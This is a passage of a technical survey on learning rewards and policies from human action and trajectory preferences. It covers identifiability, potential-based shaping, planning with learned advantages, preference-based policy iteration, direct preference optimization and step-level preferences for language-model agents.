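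- *Alignment*: there is some policy and some set of transition probabilities, which we can think of as the future the person imagines, such that they prefer one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues in the imagined way. The imagined future must also settle into the same long-run pattern whatever state it starts from.

The *Alignment Theorem* has two parts. First, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns express the person's preferences between partial trajectories. Second, the r in any such pair also expresses the person's preferences between the lotteries. The axioms don't require the imagined future to be realistic, so the preferences of two people with the same goals but different beliefs lead to equivalent reward functions.

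Marklund and Van Roy prove the first part by subtracting the long-run average reward of the imagined future from every reward. The expected sum of what remains is finite and splits into the relative rewards along the trajectory and a relative value for its last state. They prove the second part by comparing trajectories that end in the same state, so V cancels and only the rewards matter. To find how large a reward is, they compare a long trajectory that repeats one step with another that mixes the best and worst steps in some proportion. The break-even proportion serves the same purpose as the break-even probability in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction.

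This proof requires the person to rank very long trajectories, including sequences of states that could never occur. In practice, Marklund and Van Roy add Bradley–Terry errors, so that the error rate shows how strongly the person prefers one trajectory to another, and shorter trajectories can be enough. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The system recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state trajectories to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the value estimates were larger, and faster when both trajectories in each pair ended in the same state.

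The simulated people followed the bootstrapped return exactly, but it is less clear that real people do. In the delivery-van experiment, participants gave the value of a segment's starting state about half the weight it has in regret, while bootstrapped return ignores it. If people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs, fitting the bootstrapped model doesn't help, because the model can fit their answers by treating the mistaken advantages as rewards and setting V to zero. The separation therefore depends on how people make their judgements.

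### Does the separation survive one-step comparisons?

It generally doesn't survive if the only data are one-step comparisons in the same state. When action a leads to state s′, its bootstrapped return is r(s,a) + V(s′). Suppose again that the person expects the robot to hurry one time in five. They expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 after stepping onto the ledge, and 10 after taking the road. The ledge scores −1 + 4 = 3 and the road −3 + 10 = 7. The answers reveal only that the ledge is behind by 4, which has many possible explanations:

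| Ledge's lead in reward | Ledge's lead in expected future | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −4 |
| −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −10 | 6 | −4 |

The top row is correct. The middle row describes someone who dislikes stepping onto ledges and has no worries about the robot.

Comparisons in other states don't solve the problem. For each state s′, we can add any number to the reward of every action that leads there and subtract the same number from V(s′) without changing the one-step scores in any state. The data can separate rewards from expectations only in special cases, such as when two actions lead to the same next state and V cancels.

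Longer trajectories can solve this problem, even if they all start at the junction. A person who sees a complete, careful walk along the ledge and a complete trip along the road will prefer the ledge, no matter how often they expect the robot to hurry. Combined with their one-step preference for the road, this shows that they are worried about what will happen on the ledge. A designer who collects mostly one-step comparisons could therefore learn a lot from adding some complete trajectories.

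Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a stronger result for the case where rewards depend only on the current state. Two steps from the same state then earn the same reward, which cancels, so the comparison reveals only the person's value estimates. If the system assumes partial return, it learns a "reward" that equals V plus a constant, provided that the comparisons link all the states. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook more of them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

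Confusing reward with value can make an agent perform very badly. Marklund and colleagues describe a task with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate goal with a reward of −1 and a final goal with a large reward. The agent can stay at the intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which returns it to the common state. Leaving the common state takes a long time. Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds one time in 15 and the final goal has a reward of 20. The best policy always moves on and averages about 1.1 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate goal has a value of about 16.8 and the final goal about 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards can collect 16.8 on every step by staying at the intermediate goal, compared with an average of 2.1 if it keeps moving. It therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step,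 the worst possible average, even though the person's value estimates are exactly right.

### Planning errors

People may also have correct beliefs but fail to think through the consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the utility of outcomes separately from several imperfections in how an agent chooses. In its model, the agent may look only one step ahead some of the time, discount later results, repeat its previous action, choose noisily or occasionally choose at random. At the junction, someone who sometimes looks only one step ahead would sometimes choose to stop, because stopping has the highest immediate reward. A researcher using a model without this feature might conclude that the person dislikes both routes.

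The preferences in this study are those of three language models, not people, playing games in which they had to weigh their own payoff against a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. Allowing for planning errors gave better predictions of their choices in new scenarios than assuming optimal planning. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different explanations can fit the same choice. A small contribution to a shared fund could reflect little concern for others, limited planning or heavy discounting.

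They avoided much of the problem of unknown beliefs by telling the language models exactly how the partner would behave, then assuming that the models used this information. A designer who knows how often the robot hurries could similarly tell a labeller at the junction, but the labeller would still have to believe it and do the arithmetic.

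## What do same-state comparisons leave undetermined about the utility function?

Suppose a person has compared every pair of actions in every state as many times as the designer likes, the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the designer knows the scale parameter β. The designer can then calculate the exact utility gap between any two actions in the same state. But many utility functions have the same gaps, and the designer can't tell them apart by collecting more comparisons of this kind. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* when several reward functions explain the same feedback equally well.

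### One free constant in every state

Take any utility function U that fits the answers, and add a number c(s) to the utility of every action in state s. The gap between two actions a and b is then

[U(s,a) + c(s)] − [U(s,b) + c(s)] = U(s,a) − U(s,b),

so the predicted answers stay the same. The constant can differ from state to state. At the junction, utilities of 9, 7 and 0 fit exactly as well as 109, 107 and 100. Two utility functions with the same gaps in a state can differ there only by a constant, so if the designer knows β, nothing else is free.

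As a result, same-state comparisons never show whether one state is better than another. Someone choosing between two excellent meals can give the same answers as someone choosing between two awful ones. In the state after the road, the robot can only carry on, so there is no second action to compare and the utility there could be any number.

In a language model, the state is the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero level. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

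A designer who trains a neural network may not notice the problem, because the network outputs a utility level for every state. Suppose it has learned from many junctions that each extra metre of path width adds 2 to an action's utility. It will then assign higher utilities at a junction with wide paths than at one with narrow paths, although nobody has compared the two junctions. This difference may be a sensible guess, but it comes from the form of the model, not the answers.

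### Scale and errors

If the designer doesn't know β, they don't know the overall scale of the utilities either. This doesn't affect planning, because doubling every utility doubles every total and average, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Under weaker assumptions about errors, the comparisons determine much less about the utilities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if β can differ between pairs of actions, because people concentrate harder on some questions than on others, any utilities in the right order can fit the data. If people may also lean towards one option by default, regardless of its utility, the data don't even determine the order. An 88% preference for the ledge could mean that the ledge's utility is higher by 2, or that the road's is higher by 3 and people lean towards the ledge by 5. More answers wouldn't help, because both explanations predict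 the same ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that noisy comparisons can, oddly, be more informative than noiseless ones, which reveal only the order. This advantage depends heavily on the errors having exactly the form the system assumes.

A robot that picks the action with the highest utility in its current state needs only the order of the actions, so none of these ambiguities affects it except default leanings. The others become a problem when a system adds up utilities from different states.

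### From utilities to rewards

A designer may want to recover the rewards, for instance to plan in a new environment. Suppose the person compares actions by Q*. The optimal action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, so

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[V*(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E denotes the average over possible next states. If the system has learned Q*(s,a) + c(s) instead, its value for the next state is too high by c(s′). The reward it infers is therefore

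r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

Ng, Harada and Russell studied changes of this form in 1999, under the name *potential-based shaping*. The potential is Φ(s) = −c(s), and the change to the reward is γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Suppose the system's utility in the state after the road is too high by 5, so that it gives carrying on a utility of 15. It then infers a reward of 7 − 15 = −8 for taking the road and 15 for carrying on. Both rewards are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 7. Along any trajectory, the system subtracts each state's constant when the robot arrives and adds it back when the robot leaves. Only the first state's constant remains, which is the same for every action the robot could take there.

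Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which restates the 1999 theorem, shaping is also the only change to a transition's reward, apart from standard rescaling, that is sure to do this without further assumptions about the environment. The result also depends on the potential at the end of the episode, which designers usually set to 0. If stopping led to an end state with a potential of 10 and both routes led to one with a potential of 0, stopping would gain 10 and beat the ledge by 1.

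Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a known environment, the optimal advantages determine a reward of the form r(s,a) only up to potential-based shaping. This applies directly to same-state comparisons of Q*, because the differences in Q* between actions in each state are enough to calculate the advantages. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a related result about learning from an expert's behaviour to more general state and action spaces. In that setting, the rewards for anything the expert has no chance of doing are also undetermined.

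Knox and colleagues use a less demanding standard in their work on models of human preference. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data determine the optimal policies, even if the rewards stay ambiguous. The regret model meets this standard even when people make no errors and the designer doesn't know the discount factor.

The partial return model assumes that people compare single actions by their immediate rewards, so any constants the comparisons leave undetermined become part of the rewards, and nothing cancels them. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but each step now earns 1 and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Same-state comparisons leave even more undetermined, because every state has its own unknown constant.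 Comparisons of single steps also don't depend on the discount factor, so the designer has to guess it.

### When the environment changes

Shaping can do harm if the system uses the inferred rewards in a different environment. Suppose the unknown constant in the state after the road is −15. The system infers a reward of −3 + 15 = 12 for taking the road and 10 − 15 = −5 for carrying on, which again gives a total of 7. Then a landslide blocks the road halfway, so the episode ends after the first stretch. Taking the road now has a true total of −3, but a robot that plans with the inferred rewards computes a total of 12 and takes the road.

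This wouldn't happen if the system had recorded the extra 15 as a bonus for arriving at the second stretch, because the robot no longer arrives there. Shaping recorded this way is harmless whatever the transitions are. But the comparisons can't determine how much of the 12 comes from the action and how much from the arrival.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Comparisons of Q* then constrain only the average reward over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and its average reward is 4. Rewards of 4 and 4 fit the comparisons, and so do 124 and −116. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the first pair still averages 4, but the second averages 100. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, you can pick any average and find a reward function that produces it and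 still fits the old data perfectly. A real learning system would probably settle on something less extreme than this worst case, but the data don't guarantee it.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Many systems never subtract the value of the next state. They assume that people compare partial returns, treat the learned numbers as rewards and plan by adding them up. If people instead judge by regret, these numbers are estimates of the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues examine the effects of using such estimates as rewards in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

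Mistaking exact advantages for rewards does not change which policies are optimal. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. Knox and colleagues prove that, if the highest reward in every state is 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose an action with a reward of 0. No reward is positive, so no total can be above 0, and the robot can always get 0 by choosing the best action in each state. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, so Q* equals the immediate reward, and neither looking ahead nor changing the discount factor makes a difference.

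Marklund and Van Roy show that exact advantages preserve the ranking of all policies in the same environment, not just the best ones. Replacing rewards with advantages lowers every policy's total from the junction by 9.

However, comparisons in one state can't guarantee that the best action there has a learned value of exactly 0. Suppose the system has learned the correct advantages at the junction and on the ledge, but has learned an arbitrary value of 5 for the best action in the state after the road.

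| Choice | True rewards | Exact advantages | Advantages with the extra 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, then go carefully | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Road, then carry on | −3 + 10 = 7 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Stop | 0 | −9 | −9 |

A planner that adds up the numbers in the last column picks the road and loses 2 in true reward. A greedy robot, which compares only the numbers for its current state, still picks the ledge because 0 is higher than −2. The same error of 5 did no harm when the system treated the utilities as Q*, because it then subtracted 5 from the reward for taking the road.

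### Loops

The error can be much worse if the robot can return to an earlier state. Suppose it can turn back from the ledge to the junction for a reward of −1. Turning back has a Q* of −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 10 for going carefully, so its advantage is −2. If an arbitrary constant raises every number on the ledge by 3, turning back scores 1. The planner can earn 1 for each round trip between the junction and the ledge, so it walks back and forth forever. The greedy robot still goes carefully, which scores 3.

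Knox and colleagues argue that loops like this explain when planning with learned advantages goes wrong. If the advantages around some loop add up to more than 0, a planner without discounting will never finish the task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the planner will always finish, because wandering forever would make its total infinitely negative. Either tendency does harm when the best policy does the opposite.

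They tested this on simulated grids, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model. The segments in a pair could start in different states, which links the states' constants and leaves only one free constant for the whole grid. Same-state comparisons would leave more room for error. The 1,080 runs covered 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and answers with or without noise. Planning and greedy choice performed equally well in 1,005 runs. The loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of the other 75, and both methods were nearly optimal in the remaining two.

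This is good evidence that loops matter, although the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. Knox and colleagues also couldn't explain what determines the sign of the loop totals, so a designer can't easily tell in advance which bias a system will have.

One benefit of treating advantages as rewards is that the immediate numbers already contain the information about the future. In 100 grids, the standard Q-learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards, though the greedy robot doesn't need this extra learning.

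Chatbot training that treats each response as a separate task largely avoids the problem because it doesn't add up scores across a conversation. If it did, the arbitrary level for each prompt would count as reward, and the chatbot could raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with high levels.

### Correcting the zero level

One remedy is to subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers there, so that the best action always gets 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small grids, they found no difference between planning and greedy choice. But they advise against it in practice because, if people had judged by immediate reward, the subtraction would damage a correct reward function. At the junction, it would turn both of the later rewards of 10 into 0, and the robot would stop. A designer who is confident that people judge by regret can skip the subtraction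 and use the greedy policy.

Knox and colleagues prefer a fix that doesn't commit the designer to either interpretation. When a segment reaches the end of the task early, the system fills the remaining steps with transitions in which the robot stays in the end state and receives a reward of 0. Adding a constant to the reward for every ordinary step then changes the comparison between a segment that ends early and one that doesn't, so the data can constrain the constant.

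In tests on 30 grids with three-step segments, adding the extra transitions moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The effect was stronger with larger datasets. The extra transitions also greatly improved planning, which had performed poorly without them, but hardly changed the greedy policy. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains.

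The fix can't work with comparisons of single actions in the same state, because they have no remaining steps to fill. It needs comparisons of longer segments, such as stopping and staying stopped versus taking the road and carrying on.

### Data that would resolve the ambiguities

To learn whether one state is better than another, the designer has to ask for comparisons across states. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) considers choices between two state-action pairs with different states. If these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the designer can infer the difference between the two rewards. With perfect data, one comparison linking each state to the others is enough to leave only one constant undetermined for the whole environment. Including an end state with a known value of 0 fixes that constant too.

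If the question asks people to compare actions in different states by regret, their answers show that the best action in every state has an advantage of 0. That would correct the extra 5 after the road, and the planner would choose the ledge again. But the answers wouldn't show which state is better, because a person can choose the best action in a bad state. To learn that, the designer should ask which state the person would rather be in.

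Comparing complete trajectories helps even if they all start in the same state. A person who sees both routes from beginning to end prefers the ledge, and this preference contradicts the totals of 0 and 3 in the table. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), noisy comparisons of all complete state sequences determine their totals up to one shared constant. These totals are enough to find the optimal policy, but not always the reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing a single step with no step would reveal the step's reward directly, if people judge by partial return and the designer knows the form of their errors.

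Gambles can reveal the relative sizes of utility gaps without an assumption about errors, through the break-even probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. Gambles among the actions at the junction determine the relative gaps only in that state, so the designer also needs gambles that include outcomes from other states. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles over complete trajectories determine the rewards for reachable transitions up to an overall scale and a restricted form of shaping.

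That result assumes that people maximise expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested the assumption with simulated users, some of whom followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly and react more strongly to losses than to gains. For these users, a system that assumed expected utility kept choosing worse actions than one that allowed for prospect theory, even with more data. It may have distorted its reward estimates to fit the users' attitudes to risk. For users who maximised expected utility, the expected-utility system learned more efficiently.

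Even if the designer knows Q* exactly in every state, calculating rewards from it requires the transition probabilities and the discount factor. When comparisons across states aren't available, economists sometimes assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this *anchor-action assumption* to work by Magnac and Thesmar. In the junction example, it would be enough to know that stopping earns 0 and that going carefully on the ledge and carrying on after the road each earn 10. The system could then work out all three constants, but any error in the assumed rewards would carry over into the other rewards.

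Skalse and colleagues find that most types of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest combining data from several environments. For example, once the landslide has blocked the road, a person comparing the road (−3) with stopping (0) prefers stopping about 95% of the time. If taking the road really earned 12, the person would almost always prefer the road, so these answers rule out the constant of −15.

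## How are action preferences used to train a policy?

The simplest way to use action preferences is to have the robot pick the top-ranked action in every state. Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on what the person was comparing.

### Why local choices can be enough

If the person ranks actions by Q*, picking the top one is optimal. Q* assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, and the robot behaves that way by picking the top action in each later state too. Knox and colleagues point out that no further policy improvement is then needed.

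The person might instead rank actions by how well things will go if the robot takes the action and then follows its current policy π. This value is written Q^π. Picking the top-ranked action in every state gives a new policy that is at least as good as the old one. If the robot follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one, it does at least as well as before, because the new policy picks the action with the highest value when the old policy is followed afterwards. By the same reasoning, following the new policy for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, and so on for any number of steps.

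For example, suppose the robot's policy is to take the road at the junction and to hurry on the ledge. Under this policy, taking the ledge has a value of −21 and taking the road has a value of 7, so the person prefers the road. On the ledge, they prefer going carefully (10) to hurrying (−20). Under the new policy, the robot still takes the road, but it would go carefully on the ledge. Taking the ledge now has a value of 9, so when the person compares the actions at the junction again, they prefer the ledge and the robot switches to it.

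The first round didn't improve the robot's total from the junction, but it was necessary. If the designer had asked only about states the robot visited, nobody would have compared the actions on the ledge, and the robot would have taken the road forever.

The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives the exact change in value from an old policy π to a new policy π′:

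J(π′) − J(π) = Σ d(s) [Q^π(s, π′(s)) − V^π(s)].

Here J is the expected total reward, the sum runs over all states, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the new policy. If the new policy always picks the top-ranked action, no bracketed term can be negative. The lemma also covers other policy changes. If the robot had switched directly from its original policy to a careful ledge walk, the bracketed term would be −21 − 7 = −28 at the junction and 10 + 20 = 30 on the ledge. The sum is 2, which equals the increase in J from 7 to 9.

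Choosing actions by immediate reward has no such guarantee. A robot that currently takes the road would switch to stopping, because 0 is higher than −1 and −3. Its total reward would then fall from 7 to 0. Asking again wouldn't help, because the immediate rewards don't depend on the policy.

### Preference-based policy iteration

In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues turned the policy improvement argument into an algorithm, *preference-based approximate policy iteration*. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

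1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try each action in a simulator and then follow the current policy. Do this several times, since the results may vary.
3. Compare the results for each pair of actions. If a statistical test shows that one action is better, record a triple.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier to predict from the state which of the two is better.
5. Form a new policy by letting the classifiers vote in each state and taking the action with the most votes.

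The loop ends when the policy stops improving or after a set number of rounds, which was ten in the experiments.

Each classifier divides one vote between two actions. Suppose the ledge gets 0.9 of the vote against the road and 0.95 against stopping, and the road gets 0.9 against stopping. The totals are then 1.85 for the ledge, 1 for the road and 0.15 for stopping, so the robot takes the ledge.

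The guarantee of improvement depends on how step 3 compares results. If it compares average totals, the argument above applies, apart from errors in sampling and classification. The algorithm can also count how often each action wins, which is useful when there are no numerical rewards. But suppose the robot's motors make it hurry 40% of the time on the ledge, whatever it learns. The ledge then beats the road in 60% of comparisons, even though the ledge averages −3 and the road averages 7. Counting wins would make the robot switch to the ledge and lower its average total by 10.

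Fürnkranz and colleagues did not determine when preferences between actions are enough to recover the best overall policy if some trajectories can't be ranked against each other. They also lacked a preference-based version of the Bellman equation, which standard algorithms use to pass values from one state to the next, so their algorithm has to simulate the consequences of every action it compares. This needs a simulator that can start from any state, which they acknowledged is a strong requirement.

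### Two early case studies

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two standard control problems. The goals were to balance a pole on a cart for more than 1,000 steps and to drive a car out of a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. Both problems had numerical rewards, so the researchers could compare the algorithm with an older one that learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. They also varied the number of actions from 3 to 17 by dividing the same range of forces more finely.

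As the number of actions grew, the older algorithm succeeded less often, while the preference-based one did about as well as before. The likely reason, as the table shows, is that when many actions are similar, one is rarely clearly the best, but some pairs still have a clear order.

| Task | Actions | States used: older algorithm | States used: preference-based | Possible pairs used: older algorithm | Possible pairs used: preference-based |
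|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

A variant compared only two random actions in each state. With the same number of preferences, it worked about equally well but needed more simulation. Ten trials give up to 20 comparisons if they cover all five actions in two states, but at most 5 if they cover one pair in each of five states. If a person supplies the preferences, the amount of simulation may matter less than the number of questions, so comparing single pairs from many states could be reasonable.

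In the other case study, the simulated cancer trial described earlier, the algorithm trained on 1,000 virtual patients and chose each month among four doses, from 10% to 100% of the maximum. For each pair of doses in a state, it simulated ten pairs of courses of treatment and recorded a preference if one dose led to the better course significantly more often.

On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any constant dose or random doses. No random mixture of the constant doses could match it on both tumour size and toxicity. But Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't compare the learned policy with one trained on the earlier numerical rewards, so the result shows that the method can work without a numerical reward, but not that it works better than using one.

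### Using the policy's probabilities as utilities

A policy that gives each action a probability already ranks the actions, so a system can train it on preferences without estimating utilities separately. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called the Dual-Feedback Actor. Its loss, averaged over the recorded triples, is

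−log σ(α[log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)]),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π(a|s) in place of the utility and α in place of the scale parameter β.

Suppose again that the person chooses the ledge over the road 88 times out of 100. The loss is lowest when the policy takes the ledge about 7 times as often as the road if α is 1, and about 54 times as often if α is ½. A smaller α therefore makes the trained policy take the preferred action more often.

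Khorasani and colleagues prove that this training can lead to a policy that is optimal in a particular sense. They assume that the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the *soft-optimal* action values as utilities. These values add a bonus to the rewards for keeping the policy's choices varied, as measured by their entropy, and λ sets the size of the bonus. They also assume that the designer samples pairs of actions uniformly and that training can adjust each action's probability separately in every state. The loss then has a unique minimum, at which

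π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)/α),

where Q* here stands for the soft-optimal value. If λ = α/β, this is also the policy that maximises expected reward plus the bonus.

At the junction, the bonus hardly changes the action values, because one of the two actions on the ledge is far better than the other. When α and β are both 1, the policy takes the ledge 88% of the time and the road 12%, so it errs as often as the labeller. When α is ½, it takes the ledge 98% of the time.

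The assumption about people is less natural in other cases. For example, a state with two equally good actions has a soft-optimal value λ log 2 higher than a state with only one of them, so a person would have to give the robot credit for having a choice even when the choice doesn't affect the result. The discrepancy is small if λ is small.

The theorem holds even if the values aren't optimal. If the answers follow the system's current estimates of its action values, minimising the loss is exactly the policy improvement step of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that uses the same entropy bonus. The preferences then improve the policy one round at a time, as in the 2012 algorithm.

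Khorasani and colleagues compared their algorithm, the Dual-Feedback Actor, with Soft Actor-Critic on six simulated control tasks, such as walking, hopping and swimming. The system generated the preferences itself, without human participants. It learned action values from numerical rewards, then compared the action it had taken in a past state with the action from the most similar state in its memory and labelled the one with the higher estimated value as preferred. Over 10 million steps and five runs per task, the Dual-Feedback Actor matched or outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, and its performance fluctuated less during training.

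The experiment by Khorasani and colleagues is evidence that a policy can learn from the order of action values without using their sizes. It is weaker evidence for their conclusion that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance, because the synthetic preferences came from values that the system had learned from those rewards.

In another test, a robot moved for 20 steps around a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards in some squares, and 40% of its moves went in the opposite direction from the one chosen. Simulated annotators compared whole trajectories by total reward. The Dual-Feedback Actor outperformed methods that first fit a reward model, and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that knew the true rewards. The main results used the majority vote of 500 annotators, which is right about 99% of the time if each annotator is right 55% of the time. Khorasani and colleagues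 report the same pattern with fewer annotators and on larger grids. Neither this test nor the control tasks used same-state comparisons from people.

On the grid, the policy performed best when α was 0.001 and learned almost nothing when α was 1. Performance also fell when α was as low as 10⁻⁸, which Khorasani and colleagues attribute to an overly random policy. By their theorem, the policy would be nearly deterministic at that value if training finished. But the gradient of the loss is proportional to α, so the policy probably hadn't moved far from its random starting point.

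### Direct preference optimization

Language models can learn from preferences in a similar way, with the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. The standard method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It aims for high reward while staying close to a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. If κ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference, the best policy is

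π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = κ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + κ log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is far too expensive. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when someone compares them. With a scale parameter of 1, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

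P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ at x) = σ(κ log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − κ log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

The system can therefore train the policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. The term κ log Z(x) is the state's unknown constant, which makes rewards hard to recover but does not interfere with training the policy.

The trained policy depends on the reference policy as well as the preferences. Suppose the reference policy takes the road nine times as often as the ledge, and people choose the ledge 88% of the time. With κ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the ledge by about 7.3, so the robot still takes the road slightly more often. With κ = ½, training multiplies those odds by about 54, so the robot takes the ledge about six times as often as the road.

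Khorasani and colleagues note that direct preference optimization tends to produce nearly deterministic models, which give less varied responses. One likely reason is that most datasets contain only one judgement per pair of responses, so nothing stops the estimated gap between the two from growing.

### What happens when a conversation has many turns

Z is harder to cancel when people compare whole conversations, because each turn has its own state and so its own Z. Two conversations that start with the same prompt share the first Z, but later pass through different states. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) therefore argues that the original derivation is only suitable for a single turn. It changes the penalty to apply to how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action, so that Z no longer depends on the state.

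Conversations of different lengths still contain different numbers of these constants. The 2024 method adjusts for length, while *SDPO* (2025) compares shorter segments whose lengths the designer can control. Khorasani and colleagues add that the existing theory covers only one-step choices and tasks where the result of every action is certain. Users can reply in many ways, so the theory doesn't cover most real conversations.

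Comparing two responses to the same conversation history avoids the problem of comparing actions from different states. But labellers must then consider how each response affects the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may look worse than a confident guess but lead to a better answer two turns later. If labellers judge only the immediate response and prefer the guess, the model learns to guess when it should ask.

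*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) defines an action's value in terms of preferences. The value of a response reflects how the conversation that follows it would compare with one that another policy produces from the start. Updating the policy separately in each state can then improve it for whole conversations.

### Step-by-step preferences for language-model agents

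Same-state comparisons have become common in training language-model agents, which use tools or interact with users over many steps. These comparisons can produce more preference pairs from the same data. In the dialogue games of *Playpen* (2025), matching successful games with failed ones that had the same starting point gave about 10,000 pairs, while matching individual turns with the same history gave about 86,000. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that training on individual turns may introduce extra noise.

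These systems usually generate the preferences automatically, so they need a way to decide which action is better. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the 2012 algorithm. A stronger model suggests five alternative actions at each step of an agent's failed attempts. A scoring model then picks out steps where the agent's action looks bad and an alternative looks good. The agent takes the alternative and continues by itself to the end. If it succeeds, the system records the alternative as preferred to the original action.

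This checks that the alternative works for the agent in training, as the policy improvement argument requires, and not just for the stronger model. After training, the agent answered 49.5% of 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, a 37% relative improvement over its score before this training. The training needed preferences at only 16% of steps. But an alternative can succeed by luck in a single continuation, and the original action might also have succeeded on another try. Fürnkranz and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating their simulations and applying a statistical test.

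Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid continuations. They take the preferred action from an expert's recorded trajectory. The model being trained then proposes four actions for the same state, and they discard any that amount to the same decision as the expert's. The rejected action is the remaining proposal that the model was most likely to take. They also train on each pair in several text formats, so that the model learns the decision rather than the formatting.

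On simulated retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, this method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% with imitation alone to 41.4%. An online reinforcement learning method, which needs complete attempts in the environment, reached 40.0%. This method avoids that requirement by assuming, without checking, that the rejected action is worse. If the expert takes the road and the model would have taken the ledge carefully, the model is trained to avoid the ledge even though it was the better route.

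*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) splits preferences between whole trajectories into comparisons between steps by matching each state in the better trajectory with a similar one in the worse. Because the matched states are not identical, their constants may not cancel exactly. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) compares possible next steps after the same beginning. The comparison requires only knowing which step is more likely to lead to success, not the actual probability, and the method uses a minimum margin to make the preferences more reliable.

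### Preferences from human interventions

Action preferences can also come from a person who takes over the controls, as in the robot headset system described earlier. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends these preferences to states the agent hasn't reached yet. This is useful because early interventions keep the agent out of dangerous states, leaving little data on how to act in them.

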